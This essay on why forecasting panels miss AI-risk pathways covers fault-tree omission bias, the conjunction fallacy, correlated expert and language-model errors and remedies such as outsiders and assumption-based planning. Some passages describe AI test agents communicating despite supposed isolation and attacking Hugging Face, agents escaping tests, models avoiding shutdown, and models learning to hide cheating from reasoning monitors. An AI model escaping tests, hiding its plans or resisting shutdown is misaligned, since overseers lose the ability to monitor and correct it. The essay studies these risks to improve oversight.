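In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice that part of a fault tree is missing. Their tree of reasons a car might fail to start had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some participants saw the full tree, and others saw one without three of the named branches. Both groups were warned in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. Participants then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause.

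Anyone who noticed the missing causes should have moved those causes' share to "all other problems". The table shows how far people did this, using figures from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account by the same researchers.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have become | What they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
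| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved about 40 percent of the missing share to "other", while students who saw the same shortened tree moved 16 percent. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which slightly understates the difference. These groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

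In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a starting failure from any cause to be less likely. An incomplete model of AI risk would hide some decisions to avoid, and it could also make the harm look less likely to readers than a complete model would.

The experiment compares one group's estimates with another's, not with records of real breakdowns. People who see the shortened tree underestimate the missing causes relative to people who see the full one, but the full tree may not produce the right answer. Showing people more branches can also push their estimates too high. If someone gives every named route at least a 1 percent chance, then 100 independent routes add up to at least a 63 percent chance of harm, however far-fetched each one is.

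Kaplan and Garrick's extra row for unlisted scenarios relies on people being able to estimate the probability of what they haven't listed, and these results suggest that they will usually estimate it too low. The researchers in the 2020 survey of AI risk scenarios gave unlisted scenarios a median of 20 percent, which may also be too low, since the mechanics gave "other" about the same share when they should have given it twice as much.

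*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations, namely that unnamed causes are harder to bring to mind, that people are unsure which category a cause belongs to, and that they trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. It found that difficulty bringing causes to mind was a broad threat to likelihood estimates, and that unclear categories sometimes added to the problem.

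Asking people to think of more causes, the obvious remedy, can make them underestimate the causes they have missed. In the 2000 experiments, people who had to produce more reasons for a failure found the task harder and then gave "all other problems" a smaller share. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few causes were left. This mostly affected people who knew less about the subject. An analyst should still ask for a long list of pathways, but it would be better to have someone who didn't write the list estimate how much is missing.

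Slovic and colleagues also describe pathways to harm that experts have tended to miss. A single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. Experts have also been slow to notice harm that builds up gradually and have failed to foresee how people respond to safety measures. For example, dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain, so average yearly losses can rise.

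An analyst could use these cases as a checklist for AI. Based on the levee case, the analyst could ask whether a new safeguard would lead a company to use its model in more dangerous settings. If so, the decision to avoid may be the decision to expand the model's use, which a tree built around missing safeguards would leave out.

### Detailed stories and imagined events

People also give too much weight to some of the pathways they do see. The probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of either one, but Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often judge as if it could. They called this the conjunction fallacy.

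*Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment at a forecasting congress in July 1982 with 115 professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. One group rated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group rated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave the higher probability, although the first statement covers every case in the second and many others. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe.

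Scenario writers routinely give reasons for the outcomes they describe. "Attackers adapt a released model, the defences miss it, and the grid fails" may well sound more likely than "AI contributes to a grid failure". If an analyst asked people for the probability of each whole story, their estimates would probably be too high for the most carefully written ones.

In the best-known version of the conjunction problem, participants read about Linda, who took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. Many rank "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". Critics suggested that people read the shorter statement as "a bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case they may not be making a mistake.

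Collins quotes a reply to this objection in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version with 86 people in which each person saw only one of the two statements, along with four others to rank. The longer statement had an average rank of 3.3 and the shorter one 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. The longer statement couldn't have changed how people read the shorter one, because nobody saw both. The analysts at the congress also saw only one statement each, so the objection doesn't explain their answers either.

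*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants, tested the disputed claim that the bias disappears when the question is about frequencies or has less ambiguous wording. Neither change eliminated the bias for the character Linda. For a second character, James, the replication found no bias to begin with. Paying people for correct answers helps a little. Across experiments with 3,276 people, payment raised the odds of a correct answer by about 40 percent, and larger payments worked no better than small ones.

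The bias therefore seems real but depends on the story. Analysts can reduce its influence by asking about each step separately and multiplying the probabilities themselves. This can create the opposite error, though, if people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain. Someone who never gives a step more than 99 percent would give a chain of 100 steps at most 37 percent, even if every step was practically guaranteed.

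Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. He reported in 1978 that people judged the outcome they had imagined to be more likely. Someone who spends a week writing a pathway presumably imagines it more thoroughly than these participants did, which supports Carpenter and colleagues' proposal to separate the writers from the estimators.

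A recent event can have a similar effect. Slovic and colleagues note that sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then fall as memories fade. After the break-in at Hugging Face, analysts will probably receive more stories about AI agents that escape from tests. Some of this increase is sensible, because the incident showed that such an escape was possible. But fewer stories about other pathways would not mean that those pathways had become less important.

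Overconfidence makes shared biases and assumptions harder to notice. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance of all seven ranges missing would have been less than 1 percent.

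An analyst can't correct for these biases by raising or lowering every estimate by the same amount, because people overrate detailed pathways and underrate missing ones. The bigger danger is that companies will focus on the decisions in the most vivid stories.

### What predictors read and who they are

People with the same bias are more likely to make the same mistake if they also have the same information. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. On average they thought accidents killed as many people as diseases did, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. Two newspapers on opposite US coasts had printed more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases.

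Participants' estimates closely followed the number of deaths each newspaper reported, with correlations of 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other after controlling for the true number of deaths. This doesn't prove that the newspapers caused the errors, since editors may print what readers already care about. But the two papers' coverage was so similar that reading both would hardly have helped.

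AI risk specialists also read much of the same material. A possible example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, whose past predictions, mostly on short-range political and economic questions, had been unusually accurate. Participants worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and tried to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

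The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, and four were exactly 5 percent. A commentator on the results inferred that the experts had anchored on this figure, meaning they started from it and didn't move far enough away. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the question used different examples and asked for odds.

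This suspicion is reasonable, but it is the commentator's inference. The survey shows that the public is easily anchored, which may not be true of people who have thought about the question for years. The superforecasters had the same material and finished far below 5 percent. The experts may also have ended up near the earlier estimates because they found the same arguments convincing. Organisers of a future tournament could test the idea by randomly assigning participants different lists.

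Participants' recollections suggest other kinds of imitation. One, who had put the risk of extinction at 22 percent, thought many others had treated a well-known estimate of 10 percent as the pessimists' position and hadn't wanted to look more extreme. Another remembered that about an eighth of their group had put their own numbers into a published model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The model multiplies the probabilities of a series of premises, such as that companies will have strong incentives to build AI systems that can plan and act.

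When the goal is to identify decisions to avoid, borrowing someone else's model is worse than borrowing their probability estimates. Predictors who assign probabilities to the same set of premises can disagree about every number and still describe only one pathway.

Many of the experts also knew one another's ideas before the tournament began. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and it has funded a lot of work on AI risk. People who already worry about AI are more likely to join the movement and to study the danger for a living. A survey of specialists therefore includes few of the people who looked at the arguments for AI risk and found them weak.

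In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised research on existential risk more broadly, arguing that it relied on philosophical and technological beliefs that most people don't share. They said the field needed a wider range of methods and more democratic control, and they worried that researchers might hesitate to criticise ideas favoured by its main funders. Defenders of the field reply that people don't need unusual philosophical beliefs to worry about a disaster that would kill people alive today.

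That reply is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the danger because of who studies it, but it doesn't address the worry about omitted pathways. A danger can be real even if the people studying it have a narrow idea of how it would come about and who could prevent it.

Severin Field's 2025 survey found that AI experts fell into two main groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they can't. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Their unfamiliarity might explain their lack of concern, but people who see no problem also have little reason to read about it. Experts who see AI as a tool would probably write scenarios mostly about misuse, and those who see it as an agent mostly about loss of control, so a panel drawn from only one group would miss decisions that the other would find.

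### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and concerned experts

A long and careful discussion should bring people closer on AI risk if they disagree mainly because they have read different things. The Forecasting Research Institute held such a discussion in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical about the danger and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

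Over eight weeks the participants read background material, held video calls and argued online. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover.

| Group | At the start | At the end |
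|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have caused the disagreement. Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of it either. Participants looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. Of those they found, the best for bringing the groups together was whether evaluators would find that AI systems had certain dangerous abilities, such as avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow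 the 22.7 percentage point gap between the groups by only 1.2 points.

At least half of the participants in each group had a question about as informative to them as the one in the following example. A concerned participant starts with an estimate of 25 percent and thinks a certain event has a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. The estimate falls to about 6 percent if the event happens and rises to about 30 percent if it doesn't. The answer to such a question can change one person's estimate considerably without bringing the two groups much closer.

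The deeper differences were about what to compare AI with. Sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, and so thought rapid extinction unlikely. Concerned participants started from how more intelligent species, such as humans, have driven less intelligent ones to extinction. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. Eight weeks of discussion can't test these starting points, which shape a whole pathway.

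The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included other severe outcomes, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance and the median concerned participant 40 percent. So the sceptics did not think AI was safe. They could probably have described many pathways to serious harm, most of them slower than the concerned group's.

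The groups also disagreed about how well society would respond to dangerous AI. If everyone who supplies pathways assumes that governments will do nothing, the analyst may treat inaction as a fixed condition in the causal model. If they all assume that governments will respond in time, the analyst may leave out the pathways where governments don't. The analyst needs both kinds of predictor to see that the government's response is a decision node.

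The project shows that putting opponents in the same discussion isn't enough to remove the assumptions each side arrived with. It can't show how common either view is, since it had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed.

### What sceptics and AI companies assume

Superforecasters also share habits and experiences. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the 2022 tournament, reported that many of his colleagues suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He found this understandable because they had read decades of headlines overstating what AI could do.

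The tournament's scoring may also have encouraged agreement. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for many decades, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers rewarded people who accurately predicted what the other forecasters would say. Superforecasters scored better than experts, and those with high scores tended to give lower estimates of the risk. This could reflect better judgement, but the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting the views of other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups predicted the experts' views about equally well.

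Some of the predictors' assumptions about AI have already proved wrong. In 2022, the median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, seems to have cost roughly $60 million, although that figure is uncertain. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating AI progress.

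These results are a good reason to distrust the assumption that AI will develop slowly, but early results favour people who expect fast progress, because a forecast that something won't happen by 2030 can fail in 2026, while a forecast that it will can't fail until the end of 2030. *AI 2027* made the opposite mistake, predicting faster progress than occurred. A forecaster can also underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right that companies and governments would manage the danger.

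People who work in the AI industry have other reasons to agree. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending most on AI are often the ones predicting the earliest arrival of AGI. A company may forecast rapid progress to justify its spending, and investors may then take the spending as evidence that the forecast is right. Companies may also spend heavily to avoid falling behind if a rival's forecast turns out to be right, even when they doubt that AGI is close.

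Shared assumptions could affect the pathways that predictors describe as well as the dates they give. Employees who see their AI company's expansion as inevitable may write scenarios about how to make each new model safe without considering whether to build it. Those scenarios would be useful for finding technical mistakes but much less useful for questioning the pace of development.

However, Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. An analyst should therefore look for shared assumptions in the pathways themselves rather than infer them from the predictors' employers.

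### Telling common evidence from common error

When predictors rely on the same source, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that source. Ten engineers who call a bridge unsafe because they all read the same inspection report may be right, since the report may be excellent, but they would agree just as strongly if it were faulty.

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) presents a mathematical model of why judges agree. Some factors in the model describe the judges, such as how much weight they give to each cue and how consistent they are. Others describe the cues, and the most important factor was how strongly the cues are correlated with one another, which means two judges can agree even if they looked at different cues.

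AI forecasters who use different evidence can still make the same mistake, which is easy to overlook. Suppose one forecaster follows benchmark scores, another company revenue and a third spending on computing power. All three measures have been rising together, so the forecasters will tend to agree that AGI is getting closer. If progress towards AGI stalled while companies went on spending and selling, all three forecasters could be wrong.

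Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues regard these methods as independent, so they treat the shared movement as a stronger signal than any one of them. The methods work differently, but the people who answer surveys and trade in prediction markets can read the same models and hear the same company announcements. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasting draws on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and recommend bringing in historians of technology and cognitive scientists, among others.

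One way to detect a shared error is to change something that shouldn't affect people's answers. The faults that stop cars from starting don't depend on which diagram a participant sees, so any difference between the groups in the fault-tree experiment must come from the diagram or from chance. Sarma and colleagues report that different ways of asking about the same definition of AGI can move experts' dates by 10 to 15 years. The evidence about AI is the same whatever the wording, so experts' dates could be that much closer together because everyone answered the same version of the question.

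An analyst could also ask each predictor which facts their pathway depends on, and whether they would still believe it if one of those facts turned out to be false. If ten people cite the same test result and would all drop the pathway without it, the analyst should check the test. If they would keep the pathway anyway, the test result wasn't their real reason, and the analyst should ask what was.

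Predictors' views may depend partly on other people's opinions. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The organisers thought participants most likely had a sensible reason for this, since if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something surprising has probably happened. But participants may also simply defer to their peers, and the organisers couldn't separate the two explanations. If everyone waits for others to change their minds first, a group can keep a mistaken belief long after its members have privately begun to doubt it.

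Asking for evidence is especially worthwhile when every pathway contains the same condition. For example, AI companies might race one another whatever happens in every story in a scenario set. The predictors have good evidence for a race, because the companies do compete fiercely. They have less evidence that nothing can slow it, and Anthropic's decision to delay the training of its next model is a small piece of evidence that something can. An analyst who assumed that nothing could slow the race would not list failing to seek an agreement with rivals among the decisions to avoid.

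## Why more predictors do not remove a shared error, and what can

Adding more predictors reduces the errors that people make separately, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low when they are averaged. If everyone is wrong in the same direction, the average is wrong too, however many people are asked.

### How many independent predictors a panel is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how quickly extra opinions lose their value. Suppose n predictors estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the error in their average is then

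σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m predictors with independent errors, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent predictors the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Size of panel | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.3 | Worth if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

When predictors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, twenty predictors are equivalent to about three independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above 3.33. The first five already provide about two thirds of that limit.

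To measure the correlation, an analyst needs questions with known answers. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used such questions from 28 expert panels in studies at Delft University of Technology. They recorded whether each expert's estimate was above or below the true value, then measured how strongly the experts' errors tended to go in the same direction. In a panel of eight experts on how material from a nuclear accident disperses, the average correlation was about 0.55, which would make the panel equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts. Five investment managers who forecast office rents in Dutch cities had an average correlation of 0.32, which would make them equivalent to about 2.2. These conversions are rough because the formula requires the size of each error as well as its direction.

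The nuclear panel's answers show such a correlation. All eight experts were too low on 8 of the 23 test questions. If each expert had been too low just as often but independently of the others, we would expect this to happen less than once.

Other panels did better. Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of them, fewer than they thought many people would have expected. But most of the panels that passed had answered few test questions, so some may have had a dependence that the test was too weak to detect.

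Broomell and Budescu list higher correlations from earlier research, including 0.60 among 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine and more than 0.8 among economic forecasters. But these are correlations between judgements, and good forecasters agree partly because they are right. Putting them into the formula would make the panels look worse than they were.

Statisticians can try to correct for correlation when they combine estimates. *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) examined the whole Delft database and found that, where experts' judgements were correlated, models that allowed for this made better forecasts. Kallen and Cooke's own attempt on the nuclear panel did worse than giving every expert equal weight, scoring 0.0001 against 0.15 on a measure of calibration where higher is better. Such a correction mainly helps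 an analyst judge how much less confident to be, and it can't supply information that nobody on the panel had.

### Panels of language models

A thousand people who all consult the same few language models may also be worth far fewer than a thousand independent predictors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models are worth 1.2 independent forecasters, and any number of equally correlated models would be worth at most 1.3.

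Part of that correlation comes from how Spiro measured error, as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any assumptions about the events. The result is good evidence that averaging the three models' forecasts gains little, but weaker evidence that their forecasts rest on the same false assumptions. The models did share at least one bias, because all three overestimated the chance of a yes answer, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

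Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, human forecasts moved towards the answers the models later gave, but only as much as their movement towards the truth would explain. This is only partly reassuring, because the study had about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also used the first forecasts made after 1 February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, and Metaculus forecasters are probably less likely than most people to defer to a chatbot.

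The influence may run mostly from people to models. Before ChatGPT, Metaculus forecasters were most biased on largely the same subjects on which the models were later biased. With only five subject categories, this could be chance. If it isn't, models learned these biases from human writing, and asking a model would be a poor way to check an assumption that is already common among people.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had made them, so an analyst can't get independent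 errors simply by using the best model from each company.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A majority vote is therefore a bad way to choose among pathways, because it discards any that only one model or person thought of. An analyst should keep those pathways and check their causal links.

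Some of the measured agreement may come from the format of the tests. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern across 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on a single small model. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from writing a scenario. The closest evidence on writing is a study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, which found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

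### Pathways that everyone misses

One accurate estimate hardly changes the average of a large panel, but the analyst can add a pathway to the scenario set even if only one person thought of it. A large panel is therefore very effective against omissions that people make independently. If ten people each have an independent 50 percent chance of missing a pathway, all ten miss it with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about once in 1,000.

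Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an assumption shared by everyone in the field hides the pathway from all of them. Otherwise, each still misses it half the time. The chance that all ten miss it is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 30 percent

The table shows what happens if the analyst changes the panel. The outsiders don't share the assumption, but each still misses the pathway half the time.

| Panel | Chance that everybody misses the pathway |
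|---|---|
| 5 people from the field | 32% |
| 10 people from the field | 30% |
| 100 people from the field | 30% |
| 9 people from the field and 1 outsider | 15% |
| 5 people from the field and 5 outsiders | 1% |

Replacing one insider with an outsider therefore helps far more than adding 90 insiders. Real outsiders usually know less about AI, so they may miss more. If each of the five outsiders missed the pathway 90 percent of the time, the last figure would be 19 percent, still well below 30 percent. The outsiders might also share a different assumption that hides the same pathway.

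Kim and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of hiring. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants were rejected by every firm, compared with about 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been independent. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so part of the gap may reflect justified agreement.

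### Estimating how many pathways are missing

An analyst can't count the pathways that nobody named, but the overlap between two lists gives a clue. Biologists use a similar clue to estimate animal populations, in a method called capture–recapture. They tag and release some animals, then see what share of a second catch has tags. If one panel's list of pathways is the first catch and another panel's list is the second, the estimated total is

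N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the lengths of the lists and N₁₂ is the number of pathways on both.

Suppose two panels list 20 pathways each and share 10. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. The panels have named 30 different pathways, so about 10 seem to be missing. But the formula is valid only if the panels worked independently. If they would have shared only 5 pathways without their common reading, the true total is 80 and they have missed 50. Common reading increases the overlap between the lists, which makes them look more complete.

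*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) applied the method to two companies competing for a British defence contract, both of which had to list the hazards of equipment for a land vehicle. Midway through, one had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, with 22 in common, excluding optional features that the project later dropped. This gives an estimate of about 68 hazards in total, of which the two companies together had found 56. Some omissions were surprisingly simple, such as excessive vibration, which one company missed, and inadequate ventilation, which the other missed.

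By the end, the lists had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. The estimated total was now 47, and the companies had found 46 between them. Caseley and colleagues think the analysis had probably matured, which is plausible. But both companies were working to the same safety standard with similar techniques, which would raise the overlap even if both had missed the same hazards. Both explanations fit the numbers. The numbers also depend on an auditor's judgement of which hazards match, and a different auditor made the second comparison.

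Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from every register. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because assessing the dependence between two requires a third. Suppose a third panel lists 20 pathways, of which the second panel named 10. If the first panel named 8 of those 10 but only 2 of the other 10, that would show that the first two panels tend to find the same pathways. But a third panel wouldn't reveal an assumption that all three share.

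Low overlap is more informative, because shared reading can't explain it. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops on the same day about a service that monitors patients on blood-thinning drugs. Each group had five people, with professions matched across the groups, but they used different methods. One group listed 61 risks and the other 72, and each list contained fewer than half of the risks on the other. Even if the lists had shared 30 risks, the formula would put the total at about 146. This estimate could be too high, since the groups may have looked for different risks because they used different methods, but neither group could reasonably have thought its list complete.

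An analyst should usually treat the estimate for AI pathways as a minimum. High overlap between panels is a good reason to stop looking only if the panels had different sources and backgrounds.

### Weighting predictors by past accuracy

Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge uncertainty. *Expert elicitation* explains that experts answer both the questions of interest and calibration questions from their field, whose true values are known. The analyst scores how well each expert's stated uncertainty fits the true values and how informative the answers are, then uses the scores as weights. In 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

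Weighting makes sense only if some experts are consistently better. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call the opposite view, that differences in past performance are due to chance, the "random expert hypothesis" in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*. The evidence favours weighting. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* compared it with equal weights in the same 33 studies. Weighting did better in 32 of them on the questions used to set the weights, which is an easy test, and in 26 on questions held back from setting them. Much of this research comes from Cooke and his collaborators, so independent tests would be valuable.

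None of this removes a shared error. Suppose a common assumption makes every expert's estimate 10 points too high, and expert i also has an individual error eᵢ. With weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the error of the weighted average is

w₁(10 + e₁) + … + wₙ(10 + eₙ) = 10 + w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ

Better weights can shrink the later terms, but no choice of weights changes the shared term of 10. Weighting can reduce an error that only some experts make, provided the calibration questions reveal it. For AI, the available questions are mostly about the near future, such as next year's benchmark scores or company revenue. An expert who answers these well may still be wrong about how a government would respond to an AI emergency.

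Weights also do little to help find decisions to avoid, because they apply to estimates of pathways that somebody has already named. Using them to choose whose pathways to read could make matters worse by excluding the one person who saw something different.

### Recruiting people who know different things

The formula for panel size also shows that adding one outsider can help more than adding any number of similar predictors. Twenty predictors whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.99 independent ones, and adding more people like them can raise this number by at most 0.35. Adding one person with equally large but independent errors raises it by 1, and even someone whose independent errors have twice the variance raises it by 0.5.

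The analyst gets this benefit only by giving the outsider enough weight, about a quarter of the total if the outsider's errors are as large as everyone else's. In a simple average of 21 people, the outsider would get less than 5 percent, and the panel would be worth only 3.27 independent predictors. Broomell and Budescu describe a similar result by Robin Hogarth, who showed that adding experts who lower the average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate people available.

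To choose outsiders, the analyst needs some idea of why the existing predictors agree. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) point out that shared evidence, direct communication and shared backgrounds can all produce the same correlation. Each cause needs a different remedy. If everyone relies on the same data, the analyst needs people with other data. If people copy one another, it may be enough to collect their pathways before they talk. If they all trained in the same field, neither step will help much, and the analyst needs people from other fields. Pilditch and colleagues also argue that current Bayesian tools can't correct for dependence in a network of people who talk to one another, so it seems better to prevent the dependence than to try to correct for it afterwards.

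For example, if a pathway ends in a power failure, an analyst might ask people who restore power after storms what has to go wrong for an outage to last a week. The analyst would ask this before showing them any published AI scenario.

Another option is to vary the method. In a European project reported by Amendola, Christou and Fiori (2002), seven teams analysed the same ammonia store, and their rankings of the dangerous scenarios could differ depending on whether they used probabilities. But *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* tested ways of improving one kind of numerical estimate and found that adding experts generally helped much more than having the same experts use additional methods. Restricting the panel to the most accurate individuals helped most, which is some evidence against choosing people only for their differences. However, that study was about estimates, and an unusual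 and fairly inaccurate contributor may be the most useful for finding pathways that others have omitted.

### Assumption-based planning

Planners can try to write down a shared assumption rather than hope that an outsider will contradict it. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a method for this, called assumption-based planning, for the US Army. Planners start from an existing plan and look for beliefs that it depends on and that could prove false while it is in use. For each belief, they choose signposts, which are signs that the belief is failing; shaping actions, which help to keep it true; and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

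An AI company that monitors its models by reading their written reasoning could apply the method as follows.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Belief the plan needs | A model that is going to do something harmful will write about it first |
| How the belief could fail | Training teaches the model to leave such plans out |
| Signpost | In tests where the model is known to cheat, its reasoning mentions the cheating less often |
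| Shaping action | Keep the reasoning away from the graders used in training |
| Hedging action | Add a monitor that looks only at what the model does |

The method directly identifies decisions to avoid under specific conditions. In this example, the company should avoid giving the model more access after the signpost appears. Choosing signposts in advance also makes staff more likely to recognise one. If OpenAI's test plan had listed "the agents can't communicate" as a belief the test depended on, the first message between agents would have been a reason to stop the test, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

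The main weakness of listing assumptions is that people can list only the ones they notice, and a belief that everybody shares can seem too obvious to write down. Planners could go through a plan sentence by sentence and ask what would happen if the opposite were true, or ask somebody from another field to make the list. Both are sensible precautions, but there seems to be little experimental evidence on how many hidden assumptions they uncover. A signpost is also useful only if someone has the job of watching for it and the authority to act.

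### Red teams and incident reports

A red team is a group whose job is to attack a plan or a system, often by acting as an opponent would. Its members have permission to disagree, which helps when people privately doubt an assumption but don't want to say so, but helps much less when nobody doubts it. A red team drawn from the same company or research community is more like another group of insiders than a group of outsiders in the omission table.

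A red team that attacks a real system has an advantage over one that only discusses a plan, because the system may respond in ways that neither side expected. OpenAI's agents accidentally provided such a test when they exchanged messages even though their designers believed they were isolated. Such tests can reveal technical routes to harm, but they are less useful for predicting how a rival company or a government would behave. They can also cause harm, as that one did.

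Incident reports are another source that doesn't depend entirely on what people can imagine. Caseley and colleagues cite research in which HAZOP, a structured workshop method for finding hazards, identified 71 percent of the hazards found in accident reports. The other 29 percent became known through accidents. Potts and colleagues also found little overlap between the risks identified in their two workshops and those the same service had learned about from incident investigations, staff interviews and board meetings.

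Many omissions concern hazards that somebody already knows about. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* compared the hazards identified on three British projects with those that should have been identified from current knowledge. The highest identification rates were 90 percent on a nuclear project, 73 percent on a railway project and 67 percent on the third. An AI company could avoid some of these omissions by checking every new scenario set against incidents at other companies.

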